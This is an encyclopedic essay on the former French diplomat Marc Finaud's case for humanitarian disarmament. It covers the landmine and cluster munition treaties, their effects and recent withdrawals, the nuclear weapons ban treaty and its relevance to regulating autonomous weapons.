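# Marc Finaud on humanitarian disarmament as a model for regulating autonomous weapons

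## Marc Finaud and the humanitarian disarmament approach

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to weapons law that bans or restricts weapons to prevent and remedy human suffering, rather than to balance the military power of states. Since 1997 it has led to treaties against anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) and nuclear weapons. Campaigners now want a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Marc Finaud, a former French diplomat at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is among those who have argued for the approach in Geneva, where much of this diplomacy happens. The GCSP is an international foundation for security training and policy analysis.

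Finaud joined the French foreign ministry in 1977. He was posted to Leningrad, Warsaw, Tel Aviv and Sydney, according to the GCSP's podcast *Weapons negotiations in the midst of global conflict*, but much of his career concerned the Conference for Security and Cooperation in Europe and the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. The ministry seconded him to the GCSP from 2004 to 2013. He was a senior resident fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) until May 2015, then headed the GCSP's work on arms proliferation, and is now an associate fellow at the GCSP. He therefore has direct experience of the kind of consensus-bound body that advocates of humanitarian disarmament learned to bypass. He writes in his own name and argues against French policy on nuclear weapons.

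Finaud's main text on the subject is a GCSP research paper of February 2017, *Humanitarian Disarmament: Powerful New Paradigm or Naive Utopia?* His editorial *A Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (Finaud, 2017) appeared that July, three days after more than 120 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). It referred readers to the research paper for the "humanitarian approach" that the nuclear campaign shared with earlier ones. A short conference paper of May 2018, *Can the Humanitarian Paradigm Be Applied to Nuclear Weapons?*, directly addresses the charge of naivety. The GCSP's list of his publications also includes a chapter on national security and general disarmament (2016), a paper called "Disarmament that Saves Lives" (2019) and a study of armed drones (2020). Under media interviews and citations, it lists a June 2021 article in the Swiss daily *Le Temps*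 on whether killer robots had claimed their first victims in Libya. Most of the rest concerns nuclear weapons and the Middle East, and he argues mainly from nuclear examples.

### People before states

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), defines the aim of humanitarian disarmament as reducing the human suffering and environmental harm that arms inflict, through norms. *Humanitarian Disarmament*, an earlier Harvard account by Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues (2023), includes political commitments and national laws as well as treaties. It says a weapon can become a target because it is indiscriminate or inhumane by nature, or because of the harm caused by how people use it, trade it or leave it behind. Both texts are advocacy. The clinic based its 2026 guide on interviews with fourteen campaigners, so the guide is a good source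 on what the movement thinks it is doing but a weaker one on whether the approach works.

Traditional arms control focuses on the threats governments see in one another. In 2006, UNIDIR's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* described a debate that had until recently dealt almost entirely with external threats to states. Bonnie Docherty, who led the writing of the Harvard guide, explains in *Ending Civilian Suffering* that treaties put state interests first because the state was the traditional unit of security. The rival idea is human security, the safety of people as distinct from that of states. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's online course, this idea gained prominence with a 1994 UN Development Programme report. The landmine campaign had begun two years earlier on the same thinking.

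The international relations scholar Denise Garcia distinguishes humanitarian security regimes from other international regimes (bodies of shared rules among states) by who benefits. Theories of international regimes generally expect the states that design a regime to benefit most from it. In *Humanitarian security regimes*, Garcia (2015) argues that this cannot explain treaties whose success lies in their effect on ordinary people's lives. The distinction is less clear in practice. The International Human Rights Clinic itself advises campaigners to tell governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal, and Garcia expects states to redefine their national interest rather than abandon it.

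### From evidence of harm to stigma

Neither Finaud nor the Harvard clinic sets out the method as a numbered procedure, but their accounts overlap enough to reconstruct one. It begins with evidence of harm. Finaud starts from the civilians who suffer most from the uncontrolled spread of conventional weapons, and for nuclear weapons he relies on studies validated by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Docherty and colleagues give more detail about who provides the evidence. Campaign groups document injuries and damage, survivors testify, and UN bodies circulate research. Garcia argues that credible knowledge of this kind gets a regime started, and she allows that it may concern a problem that has yet to materialise. This matters for any weapon not yet in wide use, since there are no casualty records to collect.

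The campaign uses the evidence to shift the debate from a defence ministry's question of whether a weapon makes the state safer to what the weapon does to people and whether anyone can accept it. Finaud emphasises this step most. He writes that the initiators of the nuclear ban have already led the international community to look at nuclear weapons "through the lens of human security". Military usefulness then no longer decides whether a weapon is acceptable. Garcia points out that states banned landmines and cluster munitions even though both had recognised military utility.

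Campaigners cannot sign treaties, so they need governments. According to Finaud, civil society organisations found "champion" states willing to promote negotiations. In Garcia's account, one government takes up the cause, usually because campaigners have persuaded it, and a core group of governments from several regions forms around it. The group drafts resolutions, hosts workshops and presses other governments as their peer. The Harvard account includes the ICRC, survivors and the wider public as well as states and campaigners. It describes survivors as lobbyists with their own priorities, whereas Finaud's 2018 paper describes victims as holders of rights.

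The next step is to choose a forum that no single state can block. Docherty and her Harvard colleagues treat independence as a feature of the approach, since negotiations may take place inside or outside the United Nations. On autonomous weapons, they advise looking beyond the present consensus forum. Finaud differs in tone, presenting the change of venue as the result of a breakdown. He noted in 2017 that the Conference on Disarmament had failed for two decades even to adopt a programme of work. In *Can Geneva Become Again the City of Disarmament?* (2018), he blames that paralysis for driving new initiatives elsewhere, and he would like the city's role restored.

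The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms, shows that moving a treaty to another forum can prevent a few states from blocking it. As Garcia recounts, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text in March 2013. A group of countries led by Mexico then took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and on 2 April more than 150 states voted for it and the same three voted against. The drawback is that a state that loses such a vote can stay out of the treaty.

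The willing states write treaties that prohibit a weapon and require parties to address the harm it has caused. In the Harvard account, which describes this pairing most clearly, bans and restrictions prevent new suffering, while duties to assist victims and clear contaminated land address existing suffering. Finaud makes the same point more briefly, singling out victims' rights as something the TPNW brought into nuclear law. According to Garcia, the landmine and cluster munition treaties were the first in international law both to ban a weapon and to oblige their parties to help its victims.

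Stigmatisation, the last element, means making a weapon so disreputable that even states outside the treaty hesitate to use it. Docherty and colleagues name it as current work on cluster munitions. Finaud describes the same mechanism without using the word. He writes that with the nuclear ban in force and widely supported, nuclear-armed states would find it harder to call their possession legitimate, and that the effect would reach allies under their protection and banks that finance the manufacturers. According to Garcia, loss of legitimacy usually comes before the other steps, so stigma helps to bring about the treaty as well as following from it. An activist in Geneva told her, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." This can only be true of governments that care about their reputation, which Garcia makes one of her conditions. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament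 Consortium, in *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, says that the stigma on landmines and cluster munitions has restrained the United States in important ways. It also observes that the approach emerged in a period of relative security and American dominance.

### "Utopian or naive"

Finaud grants in 2018 that the approach "may seem utopian or naive if not risky" to some "realists", who hold that states put power and survival first and will not bargain away what protects them. He replies that it has already had an effect. States used to discuss nuclear weapons only as a zero-sum contest, he argues, but increasingly discuss them as a danger to people everywhere, because any nuclear war would affect the whole planet. He also mentions Garcia's view that humanitarian security regimes have grown out of such efforts, though he attributes it to others and stops short of fully endorsing it.

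Garcia defines a humanitarian security regime as a set of altruistic rules that restricts conduct, limits a lethal technology or bans a category of weapons to prevent civilian casualties and protect victims' rights. She argues that such a regime can arise when a practice loses its legitimacy, when states and non-state groups push together at several levels, and when governments fear for their reputation. Existing humanitarian law supplies the framework, and the ICRC has a built-in role as guardian of that law. In 2015 she wrote that regimes on nuclear weapons and killer robots were forming.

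She also sets out the sceptics' objections: self-interest is everywhere in international politics, great powers lose nothing from a treaty they decline to ratify, states will not restrain the arms at the core of their security, and weapons bans do not work. (For the last point she cites an essay by Matthew Waxman and Kenneth Anderson specifically about autonomous weapons.) She answers that new norms also change the conduct of those outside the treaty, which is reasonable and can be tested against evidence. The word "altruistic" is harder to defend because, by her own account, the core states in the cluster munition talks were mainly concerned with continuing joint operations with the United States. Governments evidently join humanitarian treaties for mixed reasons, and acknowledging this would do little harm to the theory.

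Finaud's reply shows only that the conversation about nuclear weapons changed, and a realist could accept that and still favour keeping them. Finaud partly concedes the point, writing that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether the states that still consider nuclear weapons legitimate can be persuaded. He also argues that nuclear weapons are useless even on the realists' own terms, but this argument is specific to nuclear weapons and does not help against a weapon that armies find useful.

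The change in conversation that Finaud described, with states moving away from the standpoint of national security, can also reverse. Gómez Triana, Kongstad and Marsh (2024), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Change on Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported growing concern that humanitarian campaigning was losing momentum as armed conflict increased. Two years later, the International Human Rights Clinic listed governments that had left humanitarian treaties, all of them citing national security.

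### How new is the "new paradigm"?

Treasa Dunworth, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, objects to the word "new". In the *Conclusion* (2020) to a book-length history of humanitarian disarmament, Dunworth argues that the approach dates back at least to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, rather than to the post-Cold War era. The leading states of the time used the declaration to renounce bullets that explode on touching a human body, and the ICRC's *St. Petersburg Declaration* calls it the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon. Dunworth's *The Origins of Humanitarian Disarmament* traces this history through the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 to the League of Nations. Dunworth takes this longer view to show the failures as well as the successes.

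This objection applies less to Finaud than his 2017 title suggests, because he plainly does not think the humanitarian motive began in 1997. His 2018 paper opens with 19th-century efforts to regulate or prohibit means of warfare "such as biological and chemical weapons" because of what they might do to civilians. The chronology is a little loose, because the Hague Declaration of 1899 dealt with asphyxiating gases and bacteriological methods were not banned until the Geneva Protocol of 1925, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*.

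It is open to dispute whether the early bans were humanitarian at all. In *"Explosive Missals"* (2014), Keefer uses diplomatic correspondence to argue that in 1868 Britain, short of soldiers, wanted to avoid limits on advanced technology in its imperial wars. Plesch and Miletic, in *The Relationship between Humanitarian Disarmament and General and Complete Disarmament*, find humanitarian motives behind older campaigns to disarm states altogether, and see today's weapon-by-weapon version of humanitarian disarmament as narrower.

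Docherty argues in *Completing the Package* that humanitarian concerns have long informed weapons law, but that the landmine treaty and its successors established something distinctive. The practice of outvoting the great powers predates these treaties. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that before the Second World War states adopted humanitarian treaties mostly by majority vote, and that some great powers never ratified them. But the legal duty to help victims does appear to be new, and so does campaigners' participation as insiders, which Garcia says had not happened before the landmine negotiations.

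Dunworth also challenges the humanitarian outlook itself. *Rethinking Humanitarian Disarmament* (2020) takes four general criticisms of humanitarianism and finds that each has some force against disarmament: that it poses as being above politics, that it is complicit in militarism, that it carries an imperative to act, and that it sets up a "hierarchy of humanity". Finaud's 2018 paper illustrates the second. One of the arguments Finaud borrows from the American writer Ward Wilson is that nuclear weapons are clumsy relics and that warfare is moving towards "smaller, more intelligent, more precise weapons". This is an effective case against the bomb, but it comes close to recommending the line of development that leads to autonomous weapons. Dunworth treats the humanitarian approach as one way of talking about disarmament, with its own blind spots, and does not reject it.

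### Humanitarian law, the CCW and autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. The ICRC traces three of its principles to the 1868 declaration. Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and the third principle forbids inflicting unnecessary suffering. These rules govern the use of every weapon, banned or not, and they leave commanders to judge each attack. A disarmament treaty removes the weapon itself, so commanders no longer have to judge each attack that would have used it.

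The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1981 stands between the two. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes it as the main multilateral treaty in its field. Its full title refers to weapons that states may deem "Excessively Injurious or to have Indiscriminate Effects". Separate protocols deal with particular weapons; Protocol III, for instance, covers incendiary weapons.

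States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The parties decide by consensus, which keeps the major military powers involved but lets any party block items from the agenda as well as final decisions. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium records that in 2021, 2022 and 2023 Cuba and Russia blocked a widely supported proposal just to hold informal consultations on Protocol III.

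The definition of an autonomous weapon is unsettled. Garcia, following the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, uses the term for a robotic system that, once activated, chooses and attacks targets without further human input. Docherty and colleagues add that the system acts on sensor processing instead of human inputs. A remotely piloted drone falls outside both definitions as long as a person picks the target. The GCSP, speaking as an institution and not for Finaud, warns in its *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that arguments over definitions, or over whether a weapon was fully autonomous at every stage, should not distract from the growing autonomy of real systems. Campaigners focus on the person rather than the machine and ask whether "meaningful human control" over the use of force remains.

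## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

Finaud counts the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions among the successes of humanitarian disarmament. He wrote his main texts on the approach before any state had left either treaty. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how governments negotiated both. Its harsh view of the CCW is a campaigner's view, because Human Rights Watch co-founded the cluster munition campaign and wrote the report to persuade governments to take autonomous weapons out of that forum as well.

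### The Ottawa Process

An anti-personnel mine can be set off by anyone who steps on it, whether soldier or farmer, even long after a war has ended. Conflicts in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia drew attention to the harm mines did to people living there. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was the first to present mines as a humanitarian problem and call for a worldwide ban. By the time the CCW states reviewed their convention in the mid-1990s, the ICRC, UNICEF, the UN refugee agency and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, also wanted a total ban.

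The review produced only a revised protocol on mines, which fell far short of that. Human Rights Watch considers the protocol's rules too complicated and too weak for the scale of the crisis, and cites an author who blamed the requirement for consensus.

In October 1996 Canada hosted 75 states that favoured a ban. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Canada led the talks that followed with a core group that included Norway, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa. After preparatory meetings in four cities, delegates negotiated in Oslo for less than three weeks and adopted the text on 18 September 1997. In December, 121 states signed it.

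The organisers let a government take a full part in the Oslo negotiations only if it first signed a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. Other governments could only observe. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes over the text, though delegates never had to use the rule. The CCW had been divided over whether to ban mines at all, but the governments negotiating in Oslo had already agreed on a ban and could argue about its terms. The ICBL helped to defeat American proposals for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force, and the United States did not join the treaty.

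The Mine Ban Treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and any assistance with these activities. Parties have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land. They must also help victims, a duty the ICBL lobbied for in Oslo.

### The Oslo Process

Cluster munitions endanger civilians during an attack and long after it. The bomblets scatter over too wide an area to spare nearby civilians, and those that fail to explode act like mines. In 1991 the United States, France and Britain dropped 61,000 cluster bombs holding about 20 million bomblets on Iraq and Kuwait, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

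Campaigners formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. That year the CCW adopted a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of all kinds after a conflict, but the protocol did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. In 2006 Israel used them heavily in Lebanon. At the CCW's review conference a few months later, a group of states proposed negotiating a protocol on the weapon. Several others objected, which blocked the proposal under the consensus rule. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

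Norway followed the Ottawa model closely. At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed the aim of a treaty by the end of 2008. Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed, and only governments that endorsed a declaration in Wellington could negotiate in Dublin in May 2008. Norway and six partners (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) drafted the text and revised it after each conference. They did not keep every delegation's preferred wording in brackets, a UN habit that tends to prolong talks. Dozens of survivors took part as "ban advocates". Campaigners could argue over the draft in the room but could not formally propose wording. On 30 May, the 107 states in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote.

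The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since August 2010, contains the same prohibitions as the Mine Ban Treaty. It gives parties eight years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear land. It also requires them to provide victims with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion.

### Stockpiles, land and casualties

Both treaties have had their clearest effect on stockpiles. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 parties have finished clearing their land, the International Human Rights Clinic reports. Every party to the cluster munition treaty that declared a stockpile has destroyed it, though ten parties keep some munitions for permitted purposes such as training. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026)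 puts the total destroyed at nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The treaties gave governments a deadline and a duty to report, though some might have scrapped ageing weapons anyway.

Clearance is slower. At least 65 states and other areas have known or suspected mine contamination, and the amount of land cleared or otherwise released as safe fell in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a charity that clears mines. For cluster munitions, MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) relays an assessment that no party still clearing land would finish by September 2026. Nine could finish by 2031 with enough money.

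It is much harder to show that the treaties reduced casualties. The ICBL's casualty records start in 1999 and the annual count for cluster munitions in 2010, the years the respective treaties took effect, so neither series includes a figure from before the ban. The ICRC says that the Mine Ban Treaty has "dramatically reduced casualties", and a fall is plausible given the number of mines destroyed.

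The ICBL's annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% were civilians. The total for 2024 was 6,279 (UN News, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the new total to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but this is only part of the explanation. Casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 (MAG, *2025 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2025) to 1,602, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase. An ICBL report co-author attributes the rise in Syria to people returning home after the war. New mine use better explains the casualties in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country.

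The rise in casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines is more worrying for the ban. These mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, MAG reports. Improvised mines caused another 2,077 casualties. The ICBL's latest report found new use of mines by armed groups in twelve countries, and these groups cannot join a treaty between states.

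Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), citing Reuters, ranks this as the third-highest total since counting began, after a peak of 1,172 in 2022. Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, attributes 946 of the casualties to new attacks and 117 to remnants. Ukraine, where the war is between two states that never joined the convention, accounted for 927.

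Members, by contrast, have complied. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Britain and France both dropped cluster bombs in 1991 and later joined, so it is too strong to say that only governments with no need of the weapon signed up.

### Conduct outside the treaties

If stigma works as its advocates hope, it should also restrain governments outside a treaty. UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that only ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first 15 years and that 18 stopped making them. The first figure seems to support the advocates, but the second mostly shows what members did, because all the former producers except Argentina have joined the convention.

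In 2022 Human Rights Watch wrote that many of the 47 non-members with stockpiles of cluster munitions were phasing them out. The trend among producers has since been less encouraging. Eighteen non-members make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and Mines Action Canada lists nine countries with evidence of new production. One is Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but later resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

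Governments' statements about cluster munitions are a weak guide to their conduct. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions review, twenty non-members regularly vote for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Thailand is one of them, and in 2025 it used cluster munitions against Cambodia. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaigns' joint research project, cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, over alleged attacks on them as evidence of stigma. But Israel took on its American production contract in September 2025, the month the Monitor published this, so a government can evidently use the stigma against an enemy without feeling bound by it.

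In its latest report, the ICBL found new landmine use by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The small number may reflect stigma, but most governments outside the treaty were not fighting a ground war. One of the five, Ukraine, is a party to the treaty.

### Withdrawals and the war in Ukraine

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian disarmament treaty banning a whole class of weapons when it left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The remaining parties expressed deep regret and worried that the withdrawal would set a precedent.

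Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all on or near Russia's border, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) records that every EU member was still a party on 1 December 2025, and the International Human Rights Clinic counted all five as gone by May 2026, so the withdrawals took effect between those dates. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon has joined since, bringing the total to 162 parties. The cluster munition treaty has 112, including Vanuatu, which joined in September 2025.

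The damage is greater than a count of members would show, because the five governments that left, all citing their security, are among the parties with most reason to expect a land war. Realists would predict that members keep a ban only until they fear invasion. However, most parties have never faced that threat, and five departures do not show how the others would respond.

Instead of withdrawing, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful during an armed conflict. Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines and acquired them from the United States. Suspension arguably harms the ban more than withdrawal would, because a treaty on weapons of war has little force if parties claim they can suspend their obligations in wartime. Cambodia, another party, faces serious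 allegations that it laid mines along its border with Thailand, though the ICBL has not confirmed who was responsible.

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States sent them to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle News' *New monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions* (2025), a summary of that year's monitoring report. Some shipments apparently crossed Germany, which has promised, as a party to the convention, not to assist with transfers.

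The transfers brought the subject and Finaud into the general press. The GCSP list of his media interviews and citations includes "Bombe a grappolo sulla guerra" ("Cluster bombs over the war"), an article by Giacomo Butti in the Swiss daily *Corriere del Ticino* of 8 July 2023.

Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans in 2026 to transfer more cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia has fired North Korean-made cluster munitions there.

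### Whether the campaigns are losing ground

Gómez Triana and colleagues reported the concern about lost momentum as part of a series of policy briefs that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) based on interviews and discussions with practitioners. In the same series, Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *Navigating the Current Realities of Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, described campaign organisations as struggling to survive amid reduced funding, growing distrust of multilateral diplomacy and polarisation between states. They warned that earlier roadmaps "may no longer represent viable approaches", which matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the Ottawa Process.

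Funding for humanitarian work worldwide fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025, according to the 2026 guide by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. Campaigners told the clinic that they could no longer do the same research or bring survivors to conferences, and stricter visa rules and limits on access to meetings made this worse. Mines Action Canada reports that US aid cuts closed the main long-term project for victims in Laos. The campaigns and the treaties' remedial work evidently depend on a few donor governments, whose priorities can change within a year.

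Campaigners reply that setbacks usually come from particular governments or political disputes and do not mean that the norms have collapsed. They point out that states agreed the cluster munition ban in the aftermath of the wars that followed 11 September 2001. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch recalls older colleagues saying of the movement that "it is a wave and it will go up again". The guide also recommends less lobbying of diplomats in Geneva and New York and more lobbying in national capitals, where governments now make these decisions on security grounds.

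The new tactics address the problem more directly than the historical comparison does. The wars after 2001 did not threaten European governments with invasion, whereas the war in Ukraine has led five of them to leave the landmine treaty. The argument that a few states have defected but the norm is holding is also more convincing for cluster munitions, which no party to their ban is confirmed to have used, than for landmines, which Ukraine is laying while still a party to the treaty.

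## The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Many governments that once stockpiled landmines or cluster munitions later signed the treaties banning them. No nuclear-armed government has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons (the TPNW), which makes that treaty a harder test of the humanitarian method. Finaud wrote about this problem in his July 2017 editorial and his May 2018 conference paper.

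### How the ban came about

The campaign began, like the earlier ones, with evidence of harm. In 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, recalled the devastation of Hiroshima in a speech. That year the parties to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also recorded their "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. (The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and commits its members to pursue disarmament. The other members have renounced nuclear weapons.) Three conferences on the effects of nuclear explosions followed, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014 (Evans, 2021, *Questioning the status of the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons*).

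Landmine campaigners could point to people injured that same year. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified at the conferences on nuclear weapons, but the campaign relied on forecasts to show what a future war would do. The physician Ira Helfand, for example, presented a climate model in which a limited nuclear exchange causes worldwide starvation. Most governments at the conferences found this persuasive, so a humanitarian campaign can evidently win wide support from governments without a current casualty count.

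Austria issued a pledge in Vienna to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 127 states had endorsed it by April 2016. The UN General Assembly then called a negotiating conference for 2017. This kept the talks inside the United Nations but out of the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. According to Finaud, most of the nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect boycotted the preparatory meetings and voted against holding negotiations.

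Their absence made the talks quick, and delegates needed only four weeks over two sessions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of disarmament groups, gave the leading governments (among them Ireland, Mexico, Austria and New Zealand) a single point of contact and planned its tactics for each day of the conference. On 7 July 2017 only the Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against the text, and Singapore abstained. The same day the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party" to it, and Russia and China backed a similar statement the following year. Finaud had expected the treaty to take effect fairly soon, possibly in less than two years, but it took three and a half years, entering into force on 22 January 2021.

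### What the treaty requires

Parties to the treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to a UN News summary republished by allAfrica (2026). They also may not transfer or receive them, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that a party must declare whether it has or once had nuclear weapons, destroy any it still owns and remove any that another state keeps on its territory.

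Finaud describes two ways a nuclear-armed state can join the treaty. It can "destroy and join", as South Africa did when it eliminated its weapons before entering the NPT. Or it can "join and destroy", as under the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which set a period for eliminating stocks. So far no state has needed either route. Parties must also keep at least their existing level of safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Finaud thinks this answers the concern that a government could join the ban treaty to escape its inspection duties under the NPT.

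The treaty also obliges parties to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated areas, but the states that exploded the weapons are all outside it. In Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman, describes how British tests in South Australia in 1953 blinded her father. Neither Britain nor Australia is a party, so the treaty gives her community no claim on either government. In December 2026 the parties agreed to set up an international mechanism to assist victims but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They have not yet decided who will pay in the long run.

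Evans accepts that the treaty is humanitarian but argues that most commentators have neglected how far it also serves the security of states. A good example is the safeguards clause, which could have come from any traditional arms control agreement. The parties' declaration of December 2026 also supports Evans. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* that they called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state". Finaud's 2018 paper is inconsistent on this point. He writes in one place that the treaty's initiators led the world to address nuclear weapons "no longer in national security terms", and in another, more accurately, that they no longer do so from that viewpoint "only".

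### Finaud's argument for a ban

The 2018 paper starts with humanitarian arguments. In 1950 the ICRC declared the suffering from the atomic bomb "out of proportion to strategic necessity", because many victims die of burns after weeks of agony and the bomb's lasting effects keep rescuers from reaching the wounded. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that any threat or use of nuclear weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict. Finaud's editorial calls it inconceivable that their use could comply. The court was more cautious, finding that threat or use would "generally" break the law but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear-armed governments say they keep the weapons for exactly that case.

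Finaud cites climate studies of a war fought with 100 nuclear weapons, in which soot from the explosions would cause a famine affecting a billion people. The editorial ten months earlier gave a figure of two billion dead for a limited war between India and Pakistan. These estimates vary a great deal, but the argument would hold even with a much lower one.

Finaud then turns to the realists' own ground and argues that the weapons protect nobody very well, relying on Ward Wilson's book *Five Myths about Nuclear Weapons* (2013). As Finaud summarises them, the myths and Wilson's answers are:

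1. *The bomb on Hiroshima forced Japan to surrender.* The Soviet declaration of war did that, and Japan's leaders blamed the bomb because it was a convenient explanation for defeat.
2. *Such destructive weapons must be decisive.* Destroying cities and killing civilians does not win wars.
3. *Deterrence protects us.* It protects us only if it works perfectly, and its record is far from perfect.
4. *Nuclear weapons have kept the peace since 1945.* The absence of a war does not prove what prevented it, and nobody accepts that kind of proof elsewhere when lives are at risk.
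5. *Nobody can disinvent them.* People abandon technologies all the time, because something better comes along or because the technology was never much use.

The argument about imperfect deterrence is the best of these. It holds even if deterrence rarely fails, since one failure between large nuclear powers could be irreversible. The paper's examples are uneven. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 knowing of its nuclear capability, but they fought mainly over land that Israel had occupied in 1967, and Finaud says that the doctrine concerns threats to a state's vital interests or existence. Kennedy blockaded Cuba despite Soviet nuclear threats, but a blockade was more cautious than an invasion, and he may have chosen it because he feared nuclear war. Former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing revealed that he would never have used the bomb, even if the Soviet Union had invaded France.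 But he published this in 1991, ten years after leaving office, and deterrence depended on what Moscow believed at the time. The cases still show that leaders sometimes press ahead despite a nuclear threat, which is enough to support the argument.

The reply about disinvention is the weakest. People will still know how to build a bomb, so Wilson has to show that governments will stop wanting one. The evidence offered is that no government has really wanted to use the bomb for 70 years, but a believer in deterrence would expect the same record. Finaud notes that nuclear-armed states used to call them "weapons of non-use". These states also don't treat the weapons as obsolete. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) describes spending on them as "skyrocketing".

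This reply rests on Wilson's premise that nuclear weapons are too clumsy to be useful, with radiation that can blow back on the troops of the side that used them, and that precision-guided munitions will replace them. Part of Finaud's case for the ban is therefore that armies would lose little by it. The humanitarian grounds do not depend on that claim, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions show.

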